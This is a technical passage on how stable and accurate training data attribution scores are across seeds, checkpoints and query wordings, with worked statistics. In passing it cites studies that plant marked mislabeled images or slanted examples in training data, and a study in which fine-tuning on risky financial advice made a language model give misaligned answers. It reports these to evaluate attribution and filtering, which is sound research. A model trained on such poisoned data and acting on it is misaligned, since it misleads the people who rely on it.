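Because influence changes during training, a TracIn score depends on which checkpoints the user includes in the sum. With weights $\theta_t$ and learning rate $\eta_t$ at checkpoint $t$, the score is

$$I(z_m,z_q)=\sum_t\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)$$

Two invented documents show how the choice can determine the order. Document A discusses the treaty without its date and helps early on, when the model is learning the topic. Document B gives the date and helps later. The learning rate is the same throughout.

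| Document | Early | Middle | Late | Sum of all three | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no date) | 6 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| B (date) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The spacing of the checkpoints also affects a TracIn list. Each PolyPythias run provides 154 checkpoints, and 11 of them come from the first 512 updates, so a plain sum over all checkpoints would take 7% of its terms from the first 0.4% of training. The low learning rate at the start of training offsets part of this excess, but it is safer to weight each checkpoint by the number of updates it represents. Anyone publishing a TracIn list should state which checkpoints they used. Recomputing the list with every other checkpoint is a quick test of whether the checkpoints are close enough together.

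Karthikeyan and Søgaard interpret TracIn's sum over checkpoints as an average of the gradient product over the states the model passed through. Those states all come from one run, so the average doesn't cover the states that other seeds would reach. This is consistent with their results. In all six comparisons across the digits and letters, TracIn over checkpoints had a higher rank correlation between runs than the gradient product at the final weights, but a slightly lower overlap in the top tenth. Summing over checkpoints therefore didn't make the top of the list more stable.

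### Changing the query

Changing the query requires no retraining, only one more query gradient to compare with the documents in the next pass over the corpus. For the invented query, one could ask for the year of the treaty in ten ways, keeping "1494" as the answer. The two listed documents about other treaties, which match the phrase "was signed in the year", should then disappear from most lists. A document that stays on the list under every wording is more likely to be related to the treaty or its date.

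*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) uses this design to test methods that select fine-tuning data. It selects data using each of five hand-written versions of the same validation examples, which differ only in wording or layout, and averages the Jaccard overlap of the selected data over the ten pairs of versions. The same average can be used for a top-ten list.

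A list for a general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, may also depend on which queries are used, because they are a sample of all the prompts that could have been used. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, examined how much the sample matters for refusals by a 3-billion-parameter language model. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the tendency to refuse from 75 internal features of the model, then scored 200 fine-tuning examples by how much one training step on each would change the formula's weights.

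Habibi and colleagues fitted the formula to three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts. Any two samples shared two to four of the five features with the largest weights (a Jaccard overlap of 0.25 to 0.67) and 11 to 14 of the top 20. These are rankings of features rather than training examples, but the scores of the training examples depend on the same weights, and Habibi and colleagues report that the influence rankings also got worse with samples of this size.

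With larger sets of 5,326 and 3,986 harmful prompts, the rankings of the 200 training examples had a rank correlation of 0.86. The two top-50 lists shared 40 examples, against 12.5 expected by chance. These figures probably overstate the stability, because the two sets share many prompts. When one of the sets also included harmless prompts, the correlation fell to between 0.63 and 0.72. Part of that fall comes from a change in the behaviour being measured rather than from noise, since one formula separates harmful from harmless requests and the other separates refused from answered harmful requests.

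Five training runs, each queried with the same five wordings, give 25 lists. If lists from the same run under different wordings agree less than lists from different runs under the same wording, then wording affects the result more than the training seed does, and adding seeds won't help much.

### Documents that can take each other's place

Two runs can learn from the same material and still produce lists with low overlap. Near copies of a text have almost the same score in any one run. Their shared content determines where the group ranks, and tiny differences determine the order within it. If a cut-off at ten falls in the middle of a group of 40 near copies, a very small disturbance can change which of them make the list.

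Training order can have the same effect. A document that presents a fact early may lower the loss a lot, leaving little for a later copy to improve. Karthikeyan and Søgaard suggest this about the version of TracIn that credits each update separately. Changing the data order reduced the overlap in the top tenth to 19% for that version, compared with 79% for the checkpoint version, which evaluates all examples at the same checkpoints.

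Adding up the scores within a group removes much of this variation. Suppose again that each of the 40 invented dated documents has a true influence of 2, measured with an error of standard deviation $\sigma=1$. If any two errors have correlation $c$, the variance of the sum of $n$ scores is

$$n\sigma^2\big(1+(n-1)c\big)$$

The group's total is 80. If the errors are independent, its standard deviation is 6.3, or 8% of the total, compared with 50% for a single document. A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors raises the standard deviation to 14. If a new seed shifts the whole group at once, the shift still appears in the total, as it should.

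In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested grouping on a model for tabular data that they trained on 5,000 artificial prediction tasks. They knew which mechanisms had generated each task, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. They computed rank correlations between repeated attributions, both over individual tasks and after averaging the scores of all tasks with the same mechanism.

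| Method | Individual tasks | Grouped by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86 for the two levels, without explaining the difference. The repetitions also mix seeds with checkpoints, so none of these numbers measures variation between seeds alone.

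Grouping improves the correlation in every row. Averaging over random groups would shrink the stable part of the scores as much as the noise and leave the expected correlation about the same, so the improvement suggests that tasks from the same mechanism have something in common. But if each mechanism covers hundreds of tasks with independent errors, the grouped correlation should be close to 1. It is only 0.91, which suggests that some of the variation affects whole mechanisms at once, or that several mechanisms have nearly equal scores. Rank correlation is also imprecise when there are few groups. With ten groups, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.33.

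The researcher should define the groups before looking at the scores, for instance by clustering near copies or labelling the documents that state the fact. The researcher should also justify using a sum or an average, because the two can rank the groups differently. If the 160 invented documents that discuss the treaty without its date have an influence of 0.6 each, their total is 96, compared with 80 for the 40 dated documents. The dated documents have the higher average, at 2 compared with 0.6. The sum measures how much a group contributed, and the average measures how much a typical document in it did. Neither supports a claim about one particular document, so grouping is of little help to an author who wants credit for a single article.

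### A stable list can be wrong

A keyword search with BM25 returns the same ten documents for every seed and checkpoint, because it never uses the model. Its overlap is always 1, but it can't show what any of the models learned from. An attribution method can be stable for a similar reason if it relies heavily on the words in the documents or on a few documents that score high for every query.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested accuracy separately by planting examples whose effect they were fairly sure of. They added a small mark to 100 of the zeros in the training set and labelled them as ones, so the classifier learned to read a marked zero as a one. They did the same with letters. For a marked test image, the marked training images should have the highest influence scores.

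With scores averaged over 20 models, every method tested passed on the digits. On the letters, both versions of TracIn passed, but the gradient product, representer points and the influence function failed. Representer points had been among the most stable methods on both datasets. The paper is inconsistent about gradient cosine, which is reported as passing in the description of the results but as failing in the introduction.

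In the study by Bouadi and colleagues, however, influence functions were the most stable of the four methods, and removing the tasks they ranked highest also did the most damage. Similarity of internal states was last on both measures. Four methods are too few to establish that more stable methods find more influential tasks, and the results on letters are a counterexample.

An unstable list isn't necessarily inaccurate either. If different runs drew on different copies of the same text, an accurate method would return a different list for each run, and a method that returned the same list for all of them would be wrong about most. If a list is stable, the earlier comparison with a network of random weights can show whether the stability comes from the text alone.

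## Test whether an effect exceeds training noise

Low overlap between lists from different seeds shows that scores change from run to run, but a particular document may still have a reliable effect. To test this, one can treat each run's score as a separate measurement and compare the document's average score with the variation between runs.

### How much of a score belongs to the document

Write $s_{m,r}$ for the score of document $m$ in training run $r$, and split it into four parts:

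$$s_{m,r}=\mu+d_m+b_r+e_{m,r}$$

The term $\mu$ is the overall average, and $d_m$ is the part specific to document $m$, which is the same in every run. The shift $b_r$ raises or lowers all documents in run $r$ together, so it can't affect their ranking. The remainder $e_{m,r}$ is specific to one document in one run and makes documents change rank between runs.

Three invented documents and three runs are enough to show the calculation.

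| Document | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Document A averages 2 points above the overall mean and run 1 averages 1 point above it, so adding both to the mean gives A an expected score of 5 in run 1. Its actual score is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1. The squares of all nine remainders add up to 6, and dividing by the four degrees of freedom gives a noise variance $\sigma_e^2$ of 1.5. The documents' averages (4, 2 and 0) have a variance of 4. This includes a third of the noise variance, because each average is taken over three runs, so the variance due to the documents themselves is $\sigma_d^2=4-0.5=3.5$.

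The earlier formula for the correlation between two averages over $n$ runs can be written with these variances, and the result is called the reliability of the average:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2/n}$$

The reliability is 0.7 for one run in this example and 0.875 for the mean of three. If two single runs correlate at 0.5, the two variances are equal and the formula reduces to $n/(n+1)$. The mean of four runs then has a reliability of 0.8, the mean of nine has 0.9, and the mean of 99 has 0.99.

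Reliability computed over a whole corpus is weak evidence of how reliable a top-k list is. Suppose again that the 40 dated documents in the invented corpus have a true influence of 2, the others have none, and each run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Runs averaged | 1 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Tenth-highest score among documents with no influence | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
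| Dated documents in the top ten | fewer than 1 | about 9 | 10 |

Averaging nine runs turns a worthless list into a perfect one. The reliability over all million documents still rises only from 0.0002 to 0.0014, because the 40 documents contribute almost nothing to the variance across the million. These 40 don't differ in influence, so the reliability among them is zero however many runs one averages, and which ten make the list remains a matter of chance.

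### Averaging over several models

Park and colleagues averaged TRAK scores over up to 100 separately trained models and found that the scores predicted the results of retraining much better when they averaged over more models. Scores from a single model reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of only 0.096 on a two-class set of photographs, but still beat the earlier gradient methods tested.

The retrained models that serve as the reference for an LDS are noisy too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise by training several models on each random subset of the data. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance between the subsets' expected outputs. With $R$ seeds per subset, noise lowers the correlation between predictions and outputs to

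$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Even a method that predicted the expected outputs perfectly could not exceed the following correlations. The values of $\lambda$ are medians over queries.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Ceiling with 1 seed | Ceiling with 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
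| GPT-2, Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On the photographs, an observed correlation of 0.30 with five seeds would correspond to a true correlation of 0.39. Vary and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. They needed two to five times fewer training runs to reproduce the usual five-seed score with the same accuracy.

The low values for the two language models are encouraging, but they apply to large changes to the training data. If each subset contains half of $N$ documents and the documents' effects add up, the variance between subsets is $N/4$ times the average squared effect of a single document. With 50,000 training examples, $N/4$ is 12,500. Noise that is small compared with the effect of swapping half the data can therefore be much larger than the effect of removing one document.

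Separate training runs take a lot of compute, so *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests two substitutes that need less. One switches off random parts of a trained network (dropout), and the other trains several small LoRA adapters. The paper reports accuracy similar to that of fully independent models with up to 80% less training time.

Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, such as EK-FAC's missing terms between layers.

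### A t-test over five runs

Suppose a researcher trains five models on the invented corpus with different seeds. Before looking at any scores, she picks a document because it gives the treaty's date. Its influence scores average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average is $1.5/\sqrt5=0.67$, so

$$t=\frac{2.0}{0.67}=2.98$$

If the document's average score over all possible runs were zero and the scores were roughly normal, then with four degrees of freedom a value at least this far from zero would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9, so the test supports a positive effect but leaves its size uncertain.

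Five scores are too few to check whether they are normally distributed, but a sign test doesn't assume normality. If all five scores are positive, the one-sided p-value is $1/32$, or about 0.03, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.06.

Zero may also be too easy a standard, because any document about the treaty might score above it. A stricter test takes the document's score in each run and subtracts the average score of undated treaty documents of similar length. This cancels the shift that affects all documents in a run, and the t-test is then applied to the five differences.

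The calculation is invalid if the researcher used the same five runs to choose the document. In a corpus where no document has any effect and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, about 1,400 of the million documents would average 2.0 or more over five runs. The ten highest would average about 3.0, and a typical one of those ten would get a p-value of about 0.01. This is the winner's curse again. A Bonferroni correction for the whole corpus is impractical with so few runs, because it requires a $t$ of about 100 at four degrees of freedom.

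Splitting the runs repairs the test:

1. Use runs 1 to 5 to choose the ten documents, the damping and every other setting.
2. Score those ten documents in runs 6 to 10.
3. In each new run, average the ten scores, and apply the t-test to the five averages.

If the documents have no effect, their scores in the new runs centre on zero, whatever their scores were in the first five. The third step gives one p-value for the whole list. Testing the ten documents separately requires a p-value of at most 0.005 for each, which means a $t$ of at least 5.6. If the standard deviation is 1.5, a document's average score must then be at least 3.8.

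The new runs must be independent of the old ones. Later checkpoints of runs 1 to 5 don't qualify, because they come from the same initial weights, which affected which documents were selected. If a released model was used to select the documents, the runs don't need to be split, because every additional run can serve as a test.

### Attribution as a random variable

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) applies a test of this kind to every pairing of a training image with a test image. It treats the leave-one-out effect as a random variable because chance affects both the model trained with an image and the model trained without it.

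To sample it, they trained networks from ten seeds with and without each image and kept the last five checkpoints of every run, which gave 50 models trained with the image and 50 without. They did this for 150 images of three handwritten digits with 900 test images (135,000 pairs), and for 500 photographs from CIFAR-10 with 500 test images (250,000 pairs). For each pair, they computed a p-value for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero. The table gives averages over all pairs for a small convolutional network.

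| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Influence function | Gradient product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits, data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Photographs, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| Photographs, data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Training noise often exceeded the leave-one-out effect. Fixing the initial weights brought the average p-value for this effect below 0.05 on the digits, but not on the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues call gradient cosine overconfident because it barely changes between training runs, even where the effect it should estimate varies.

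The p-values are useful for comparing settings, but they aren't accurate error rates. Comparing the 50 models trained with an image to the 50 trained without it gives 2,500 differences, which the printed formula treats as independent measurements. This makes the standard error about seven times too small, even if all 100 models were independent. But the formula can also overstate the noise in a comparison between runs that start from the same weights, because it measures noise across all combinations of seeds, although each set of initial weights was used both with and without the image. If no image had any effect, an accurate test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so the averages of 0.692 and above show that the test is inaccurate.

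Pairs with low noise appeared in every experiment with convolutional networks, though Nguyen and colleagues call them rare and show their share in histograms without giving a number. A fine-tuned vision transformer had practically none, and its average p-value for leave-one-out effects was 0.786 on the digits. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to model complexity. They also cite a rise in the p-value from 0.025 to 0.370 when the convolutional network gained a third layer. However, their appendix lists 0.370 as the result of a test of initial weights, and the smaller network's result on that test was 0.331, so the extra layer may have made little difference.

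They advise reporting the variance of attribution scores as well as the mean, and trusting and evaluating attribution only on low-noise pairs. If a model has no such pairs, they say, attribution can't be used. Finding these pairs normally takes repeated training, but repeated scoring might suggest which ones are stable, because the standard deviations of influence functions and gradient products correlated well with those of the leave-one-out effects. The means did not correlate overall, and they correlated only weakly among low-noise pairs. Anyone who picks low-noise pairs by their p-values also needs fresh runs to confirm them, because a correct test at 5% would pass 6,750 of the 135,000 digit pairs by chance.

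### Predicting the whole distribution of models

A weak correlation with leave-one-out effects may only mean that ten seeds are too few. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this argument as part of distributional attribution, introduced earlier. If $P_{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of outputs over training runs on a dataset $\mathcal D$, the influence of a document is the difference between two such distributions:

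$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z_m)=\Delta\big(P_{\mathcal D},\,P_{\mathcal D\setminus z_m}\big)$$

The function $\Delta$ can compare the means, variances or whole shapes of the two distributions. Suppose every run with a certain document gives "1494" a probability of 0.9, and without the document half the runs give 1.0 and half give 0.8. The mean is the same, so the document has no influence by the usual definition. But removing it raises the variance by 0.01. The Wasserstein distance, which is how far the probabilities must move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.1.

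The choice of $\Delta$ can change the ranking a lot. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained small networks with different random subsets of the data removed, then ranked the subsets by influence. For a network that predicts concrete strength, the rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance shared 47% of their top tenth, while the rankings by mean and by variance shared 8%, about what unrelated rankings would share. A report of a top-k list should therefore include the $\Delta$ used to rank it.

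Their main theoretical result explains why influence functions can work in networks that have no unique optimum. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows one training run and tracks how a slight reduction in a document's weight would have changed the parameters. If $r_t$ is that change after $t$ updates, then

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)$$

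Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ is the curvature on the current batch, $B$ is the batch size, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains the document and 0 otherwise. The first term carries the earlier change forward and shrinks it most in directions where the loss curves upward most. The second adds a new change whenever the document appears. On average over batches, $r$ settles where $Hr=\nabla L(z_m,\theta)/N$, which gives $r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta)/N$, the influence function.

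The earlier example of fitting one number to 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows this. Training starts at the best fit, with all four points in every batch and a step size of 0.5. The tracked change for removing the 10 is −0.75 after one step, −1.125 after two and about −1.31 after three. It approaches −1.5, the shift that the influence function predicted.

The proof requires several conditions:

- Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
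- The curvature and the document's gradient are bounded and change smoothly, and neither the weights nor $r_t$ grow without limit.
- The weights reach a local minimum rather than a saddle point. At a saddle point, $r_t$ should diverge.
- The document's gradient has no component along completely flat directions, and the other eigenvalues of the Hessian stay clear of zero.
- Near the minima, following the gradient leads to a minimum quickly enough.

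Under these conditions, the tracked change converges to the influence function, apart from a possible component in the flat directions. This holds even if the loss has many minima, so the result is far more general than the textbook derivation. It still doesn't cover large language models, because developers train them with other optimisers and stop before convergence. A second proof gives the same formula for weights that follow a Boltzmann distribution at very low temperature, where only the lowest points of the loss matter.

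The experiments used small networks. On the concrete data, the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. On handwritten digits, retraining confirmed that removing examples selected with influence functions reduced the variance between runs. But in a broader comparison, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well.

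The leave-one-out results support the claim about sample size. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero with few seeds, but approached 0.9 when Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over hundreds. They conclude that influence functions can predict leave-one-out effects, but the published test used unrolled differentiation. Even if the 0.9 correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation held on the same data, the two results would only guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between influence functions and the actual effects.

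### Telling runs with a document from runs without it

*f-INE* uses training noise to measure influence. A document has more influence if it is easier to tell, from the output of one trained model, whether the training data included that document.

Two errors are possible. One can declare the document missing when it was present, with probability $\alpha$, or present when it was missing, with probability $\beta$. Lowering one raises the other, and the trade-off curve gives the smallest possible $\beta$ for every $\alpha$. If the outputs with and without the document follow two normal distributions with the same spread, a single number describes the whole curve:

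$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If the log-probability of "1494" averages −0.10 with a document and −0.16 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both cases, $\mu$ is 2. A test with a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 5% would then detect 64% of the models trained without the document. It would detect 26% for $\mu=1$ and 91% for $\mu=3$.

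In general, a single number is not enough to describe a document's effect. Removing one document might raise accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing another might raise it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so that their average effects are equal. The first matters more to someone who trains once, and the second to someone who trains many models and keeps the best. *f-INE* avoids this problem by treating training as a long series of small steps. As in the central limit theorem, the combined trade-off curve of many small steps approaches the Gaussian one, which a single number describes, and $k$ equal steps with influence $\mu$ combine to at most $\mu\sqrt k$.

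This is also the basis for estimating influence from one run. After every pass through the training data, the algorithm draws two random batches without the document and adds the document to one of them. It records how well each batch's average gradient aligns with the query's gradient, then subtracts the corresponding values for a second model trained alongside to remove trends common to both. After 100 passes, there are 100 values with the document and 100 without. The algorithm tries every threshold between these values, computes $\mu$ from the two error rates at each threshold and keeps the $\mu$ with the largest magnitude.

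Keeping the largest value exaggerates weak effects. As printed, the algorithm would return infinity whenever some threshold has an observed error rate of exactly 0 or 1 on one side only. This happens almost always with finite samples. A working version presumably limits these extremes, and the result may depend on how it limits them.

The scores are very consistent across seeds. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the average Jaccard overlap between the examples selected in different runs was 0.567 for influence functions, 0.564 for TracIn, 0.736 for TRAK and 0.938 for f-INE. If the selected sets are the same size, two runs share about 72%, 72%, 85% and 97% of their examples, respectively. How far these overlaps exceed chance depends on the size of the sets, since two random halves of a dataset overlap at 0.33 and two random tenths at 0.05.

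The gain in consistency brought little gain in accuracy over TracIn. When 20% of the digits had wrong labels, f-INE outperformed TracIn at finding them by 0.05%, influence functions by 3.8% and TRAK by 13.9%.

The largest test used Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 planted examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden or on abortion. It compared f-INE with LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance. Over three seeds, the coefficient of variation of f-INE's scores was 64% lower than for LESS. That measure divides the standard deviation by the size of the mean, so it favours a method that keeps the largest value over many thresholds and rarely returns a score near zero.

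A high f-INE score may not reflect a document's own influence. For example, a subtly biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. The average values with and without the story were close, and the high f-INE score came from a long tail of large values in the batches without it. The two batches contain different random examples, so such a tail could arise even if the story contributed nothing. f-INE's better recall suggests that it detects a real signal overall, but individual scores need checking.

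### Can steps within one run stand in for separate runs?

f-INE's estimate relies on variation between the steps of one run, and its designers acknowledge that successive steps are not strictly independent. The variance split shows why this matters. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ be the part of the noise that stays the same throughout a run, and $\sigma_{\text{step}}^2$ the part that changes from checkpoint to checkpoint. An average over $R$ runs with $T$ checkpoints each has a noise variance of

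$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{step}}^2}{RT}$$

If the variance between runs and the variance between checkpoints within a run both equal 1, averaging over a hundred checkpoints from one run leaves a variance of 1.01, while averaging over one checkpoint from each of four runs leaves 0.5. Adding checkpoints from the same run cannot reduce the between-run variance. The evidence suggests that this variance is large, since Nguyen and colleagues and Karthikeyan and Søgaard both found that initial weights, which every checkpoint in a run shares, usually changed scores more than data order did.

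Nguyen and colleagues also report that p-values fell as they added checkpoints. Their formula would produce that decline even if the extra checkpoints were exact copies, so the decline doesn't show that checkpoints can replace training seeds.

f-INE's high consistency on the digits is evidence that a single run can yield a repeatable ranking. Whether its $\mu$ equals the real separation between models trained with and without a document is a separate question. To answer it, one would train a few hundred small networks of each kind and compare, and the published experiments don't include this.

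The low-compute ensembles of Deng and colleagues have a similar limitation. Averaging scores over dropout versions of a model can remove some of the error and so improve accuracy. But all the versions come from the same trained model, so their spread can't be used as the standard error for a claim about other seeds.

### Rankings that tolerate noise

Another way to reduce the effect of noise is to choose a measure of value that needs less precise measurements. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) begins by showing how unstable the standard measures are. Wang and Jia valued 20 photographs, five of them mislabeled, by their contribution to a network's accuracy, and repeated this with five seeds. The mislabeled photographs did not stand out, and the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, which average a photograph's contribution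 over training sets of every size.

They recommend the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible subset of the other data the same weight:

$$\phi(i)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

$U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on subset $S$. Wang and Jia compare measures of an example's value by their safety margin, the largest error in $U$ that can never reverse the order of two examples whose values clearly differ. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin among measures that average contributions over subsets and satisfy a few basic axioms. The margin is defined for the worst possible error, so it doesn't depend on how training noise is distributed, but it doesn't guarantee the order of examples whose values are nearly equal.

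The Banzhaf estimate is less noisy than leave-one-out retraining because it uses every training run for every example. One trains models on random subsets and, for each example, subtracts the average performance without it from the average with it. With 1,000 examples and about 1,000 runs, each average covers about 500 models, so training noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ contributes an error of only $0.06\sigma$. Leave-one-out retraining with the same budget compares two single models per example, with an error of $1.4\sigma$. Differences between the random subsets add some error to the Banzhaf estimate, but the reduction in error is still large.

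The Banzhaf value measures what a document adds to a random half of the corpus, while the leave-one-out effect measures what it adds to all the other documents. Both can be close to zero for each of the 40 interchangeable documents that give the treaty's date. Estimating the Banzhaf value also requires training many models from scratch, which rules it out for large-scale pretraining.

### Claims about a single training run

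Developers usually train a large model only once, so the variance between its runs is unknown. They can still make claims about the run that took place. *MAGIC* (2025) calls this task single-model attribution and distinguishes it from predicting the average behaviour of newly trained models. Repeating the run without one document, but with the same initial weights, data order and hardware behaviour, would give a single definite outcome. The document's influence score can still be wrong, but the error comes from the approximation, not from variation between runs.

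Anyone who reports the effect of removing a training document has to specify what takes its place. If the document stays in its batch with a weight of zero, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, all other documents keep their positions. Deleting it and moving the rest forward changes every later batch, so the comparison also includes the effect of a new data order.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this separation of the target from its approximation as a main lesson of recent work. The two targets can have opposite signs for the same document. Suppose a document's true effects over all possible runs are normally distributed with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The document supports the answer on average but works against it in about 9% of runs. A t-test over new seeds could establish the average effect with great confidence without showing whether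 the released model came from one of those runs.

Going from single runs to the average is easier because, as *MAGIC* points out, repeating a nearly perfect single-model method over several seeds gives a nearly perfect method for the average. A developer who can't train the large model several times could train smaller models on the same corpus and measure how reliable their scores are, but the result would hold for the large model only if noise behaves similarly at both sizes. Without evidence that the scores are reliable across seeds, a top-ten list for the Treaty of Tordesillas can support the claim that these documents raised the probability of "1494" in the released model, but not that they generally teach models the date.

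## Remove the listed documents and retrain

A researcher can test whether the model would have answered differently without the ten listed documents by training new models without them. In the invented case, the researcher measures how far the log-probability of "1494" falls. A few such runs are weak evidence by themselves, because the log-probability also varies between seeds and removing any text can change it.

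### Three sets to remove

The test compares models trained on three versions of the corpus, with several seeds for each:

1. without the ten listed documents,
2. without ten random documents,
3. without ten documents about the treaty that omit its date and are about as long as the listed ones.

If the log-probability falls further without the listed documents than without random ones, the answer depends on something in the list. If it also falls further than it does without the topic-matched documents, simply losing ten texts about the treaty can't explain the difference. It is best to draw new random and topic-matched sets for every seed so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual set.

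The second version is essential when the removed share is large, although ten random documents out of a million hardly matter. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions 18.7% of the time. They removed 6,000 examples, chosen in several ways, and retrained.

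| How they chose the 6,000 | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Shift in the model's internal states | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on internal states | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Another language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered the rate by 6.6 percentage points, but removing random examples lowered it by 4.8. With 800 answers per model, the 1.8-point difference is about one standard error, before allowing for training noise. Of the 6,000 examples EK-FAC selected, 71% came from the right source, financial advice, against 50% expected by chance. That is far more than chance would explain, but it made little difference to the behaviour.

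### How many runs the test needs

Let $\delta$ be the true difference in mean log-probability between two versions of the corpus, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between seeds, and $d=\delta/\sigma$. With $n$ runs per version, the measured difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the two-sided 5% level, the true difference must be $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

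$$n=2\left(\frac{2.80}{d}\right)^2\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

For half a standard deviation this is 63 runs, and the t-test's allowance for estimating $\sigma$ raises it to 64.

| Difference, in seed standard deviations | Runs per version | Runs for all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 17 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 192 |
| 0.25 | about 250 | about 750 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | about 19,000 |

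The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so testing a single document is rarely feasible, but testing a group often is. Suppose each of the 40 dated documents has an effect of 0.05 standard deviations and the effects add up. Testing one document then takes about 6,300 runs per version, testing ten together takes 64, and testing all 40 takes six.

Even 192 runs are too expensive for a large model. At the cost per run estimated for Pythia, they would total about $77 million. In practice, removal tests use small models or fine-tuning.

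Using the same seeds for every version can reduce the number of runs needed. If two runs with the same seed but different removed sets have outputs that correlate at $r$, the number of runs is multiplied by $1-r$. A correlation of 0.5 would bring 64 down to about 32. If the claim requires beating both controls, no correction for multiple tests is needed, but the chance of passing both is lower than 80%.

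A test with too few runs can miss a substantial effect. With five seeds per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.5 times the standard deviation across seeds in either direction. A report of "no significant difference" should therefore include the interval.

### Why a document that matters can look inert

Suppose a model learns the date of the treaty whenever at least five of the 40 dated documents are in its corpus. Removing any one of them leaves 39 and doesn't change the answer, so each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero, and the 40 effects add up to zero. Removing the top ten leaves 30, which doesn't change the answer either. The model fails only when the researcher removes at least 36.

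The effects of removing documents separately can also sum to more than the effect of removing them together. In a different corpus, one document might say that the treaty came two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, and another might date the crossing to 1492. If the model needs both to arrive at 1494, removing either one makes it get the date wrong. The two separate effects then sum to twice the effect of removing both documents.

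The effects of removing data points aren't additive, even for the mean of four numbers. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing only the 10 lowers the mean by 2 and removing only the 3 raises it by 0.33, so the two effects sum to a fall of 1.67. Removing both lowers the mean by 2.5.

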